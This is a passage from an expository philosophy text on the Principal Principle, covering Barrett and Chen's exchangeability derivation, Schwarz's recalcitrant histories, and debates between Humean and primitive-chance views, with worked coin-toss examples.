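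The proof uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's. If your credences about an infinite sequence of tosses are exchangeable, you must treat it like a coin with a constant but perhaps unknown bias. For any sequence of n results with s heads,

C(sequence) = average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s)

Here θ is the long-run frequency of heads, and the average is weighted by your credence in each possible value. The law entails that θ is 1/2, so given the law, only that value remains in the average, and your credence in any particular sequence of n results must be (1/2)^n. This is exactly the credence the old principle requires, and learning earlier results doesn't change your credence in later ones.

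Barrett and Chen's law for a fair coin lets you infer by logic alone that your credence that the frequency will approach 1/2 should be 1. An ordinary law only gives this outcome a chance of 1, so you would already need the Principal Principle to make the same inference. Barrett and Chen's law also avoids undermining. A fair coin has a chance of 1 of producing a Martin-Löf random sequence, so the law has a chance of 0 of being false, and the old and new principles agree.

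For a finite history of coin tosses, Barrett and Chen use a law that requires the frequency of heads to be close to 1/2 and excludes sequences that a much shorter program could generate, and they obtain the old principle as an approximation. If history contains 2^100 tosses (about 10^30), credence in a claim about the first 1,024 differs from the claim's chance by at most about 7 parts in a trillion. If history contains a million tosses, the limit is about 0.004 for a claim about one toss and about 0.4 for a claim about 100 tosses, which is too loose to be useful.

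They add that this result may count as a version of the New Principle, but exchangeability does not yield the full principle. In the world of 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads is 1/2 if there are from 450 to 550 heads. Given the theory that the chance is 1/2, someone with exchangeable credences could be certain that there will be exactly 550 heads. Their credence in heads on the first toss would then be 0.55, but the New Principle requires 0.5.

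Barrett and Chen regard exchangeability as a precise form of inductive reasoning, and think it needs no more defence than induction does. They require exchangeability only given the law, so a person may start out suspecting that heads tend to follow heads. Schwarz has since questioned whether reasonable credences are as symmetrical as de Finetti's approach seems to assume.

### Histories that fit badly

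Histories with different frequencies can share a best system if that system rounds the frequencies to the same simple number. In a 2025 blog post, Schwarz argues that this creates a problem for any attempt to explain the Principal Principle. The problem also affects the New Principle.

Suppose a world's whole history is eight coin tosses, and let T be the theory that heads has a chance of 1/4. Suppose T is the best system for every sequence with two heads and, because 1/4 is a simple number, also for some sequences with three. Let h be a sequence with two heads, and let h′ be a sequence with three for which T is the best system.

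1. T gives h a chance of (1/4)² × (3/4)⁶, or about 0.0111, and h′ a chance of (1/4)³ × (3/4)⁵, or about 0.0037. The first is three times the second.
2. Conditioning the chances on T doesn't change this ratio, because T is true in both histories.
3. By the New Principle, credence in h given T must therefore be three times credence in h′ given T.
4. Since each history entails T, credence in h must also be three times credence in h′ before one supposes anything about chance.

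So a reasonable person must initially consider one particular sequence exactly three times as likely as another. Here the Principal Principle depends on an assumption about people's initial credences, although it was supposed to follow from what a chance theory implies about history.

Schwarz calls a history recalcitrant if its frequencies differ from the chances in its best system. He suggests that recalcitrant histories deserve less credence because they are less regular. For example, suppose that heavier coins land heads more often, and that a straight line roughly describes how the frequency depends on weight, though a complicated curve fits slightly better. The straight line is the best system only if simplicity counts for a lot. If the frequencies had been closer to the line, it would have been the best system even if simplicity counted for less. If reasonable people favour regular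 worlds, they should give more credence to the history with frequencies closer to the line.

Schwarz acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the ratio must be exactly three. Requiring all reasonable people to agree on this ratio also makes it harder to maintain that they can start with different credences.

The justification also seems to give the wrong answer when there are too few heads. Suppose that the best system for a sequence with one head also sets the chance of heads at 1/4. This sequence is recalcitrant too, since a chance of 1/8 would fit it better, so Schwarz's reasoning suggests giving it less credence than a sequence with two heads. But the principle requires giving it three times as much credence as the sequence with two heads, because T gives tails a higher chance than heads.

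A person who is indifferent to order, and who considers every number of heads from zero to eight equally likely, comes closer:

| Heads in eight tosses | Number of sequences | Chance of each, if heads has a chance of 1/4 | This person's credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0334 | 0.0139 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.0111 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |

The principle requires credence to fall by a factor of three at each step. This person's credences fall by factors of 3.5 and 2, so they change in the right direction but by the wrong amounts.

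The mismatch can be much larger in a long history. If heads has a chance of 1/2 in the world of 1,000 tosses, every sequence has the same chance, so the New Principle requires equal credence in a sequence with 500 heads and one with 550. Someone who considers every number of heads equally likely gives the second sequence about 150 times as much credence, because far fewer sequences have 550 heads. But given that the chance is 1/2, this person has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the first toss and about 0.0011 in heads on all of the first ten, whose chance is about 0.0010. So the old principle can be a good approximation for small samples even when someone's credences about whole histories badly violate the New Principle.

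This fits Schwarz's own solution, which is that only local events have chances. His 2014 derivation then works without any special preference for well-behaved histories, and he thinks this is a good reason for defenders of the best-system account to accept local chances.

### Are primitive chances any worse off?

Hall argued in 2004 that it is a mistake to think Humeans can explain the Principal Principle and their opponents can't. He suggested that a believer in primitive chances can call it "a basic conceptual truth about chance" that knowledge of chance constrains reasonable credence. If nothing in nature satisfies the principle, there are no chances, but the principle is still true of the concept.

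Hoefer replies that Hall asserts this rather than arguing for it, since Hall starts by calling the quantity "chance", which is just what Lewis had objected to. Schwarz's version of the complaint is clearer. Suppose that several primitive quantities assign numbers from 0 to 1 to possible events, and that none of them is logically connected with what happens. Why should credence follow one of them rather than another? And why should a high number be a reason to expect an event rather than to expect that it won't happen? We can't look at past cases to see which quantity has been reliable, because physicists can't observe primitive chances directly. They estimate them from frequencies, which relies on the Principal Principle.

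Hall also considered deriving the Principal Principle from general rules about reasonable initial credences, such as carefully restricted rules of indifference. But he accepted that this would not work for chances that place almost no constraints on the rest of the world. Someone who believes in such chances seems to need the principle as a separate rule of reason.

Khawaja tries to do better by starting from the rule that we should form beliefs in whatever usable way has the highest chance of producing mostly true ones. Suppose that heads has a primitive chance of 0.5. By the law of large numbers, there is a chance of nearly 1 that about half of a very long series of tosses will land heads. If your credence in heads on each independent toss is 0.5, you will be nearly certain of this, and your belief will have a very high chance of being true. If your credence is instead 0.8, you will be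 nearly certain that about 80% will land heads, and your belief will have a very high chance of being false.

A second argument is based on accuracy. Your expected squared error, calculated from the chances, is smallest when your credence equals the chance. If the chance is 0.5, for example, the expected squared error is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.34 for a credence of 0.8.

The obvious objection is that these arguments are circular, because a method's high chance of success matters only if we already let chance guide our expectations. Khawaja answers that a method can be reliable whether or not anyone believes it is. On this view, the chances themselves make it reasonable to follow the Principal Principle, and a person doesn't first need a high credence that doing so will work.

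This avoids the circle but leaves Schwarz's question about rival quantities unanswered. If another primitive quantity assigns 0.8 to heads, then a credence of 0.8 has an expected error of 0.16 when calculated from that quantity, and a credence of 0.5 has one of 0.25. For any quantity that obeys the laws of probability, the matching credence has the lowest expected error calculated from that quantity, so the accuracy argument doesn't establish which quantity we should follow. Khawaja accepts that for a propensity theorist, the connection between an event's being likely and its happening is primitive, and thinks the dispute comes down to whether one can accept such a connection.

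Khawaja also argues that Humeans need more assumptions than they admit. Nobody knows the whole mosaic, so a Humean must explain why the frequencies we have observed are a guide to the rest. A Humean could assume that we are equally likely to be in any part of the mosaic and that the order of results doesn't matter, but rules of indifference are hard to state consistently because they give different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Khawaja concludes that whether Humeans still have an advantage is an open question.

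Humeans seem to have a small advantage in explaining why belief should follow chance. Both they and people who believe in primitive chances have to assume that the unobserved part of history resembles the observed part. Given a chance theory, a Humean can then work out roughly how often things happen, while someone who believes in primitive chances must also assume that events tend to follow those chances.

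But non-Humeans can also connect chance with frequency. Barrett and Chen point out that their derivation works equally well if the law is primitive, as long as it restricts which histories are possible. The derivation requires a law that entails something about frequencies, whatever makes that law true. In a finite world, however, any such law for a fair coin must exclude some sequences that have a positive chance. A non-Humean who explains the Principal Principle this way therefore faces the same contradiction as Lewis.
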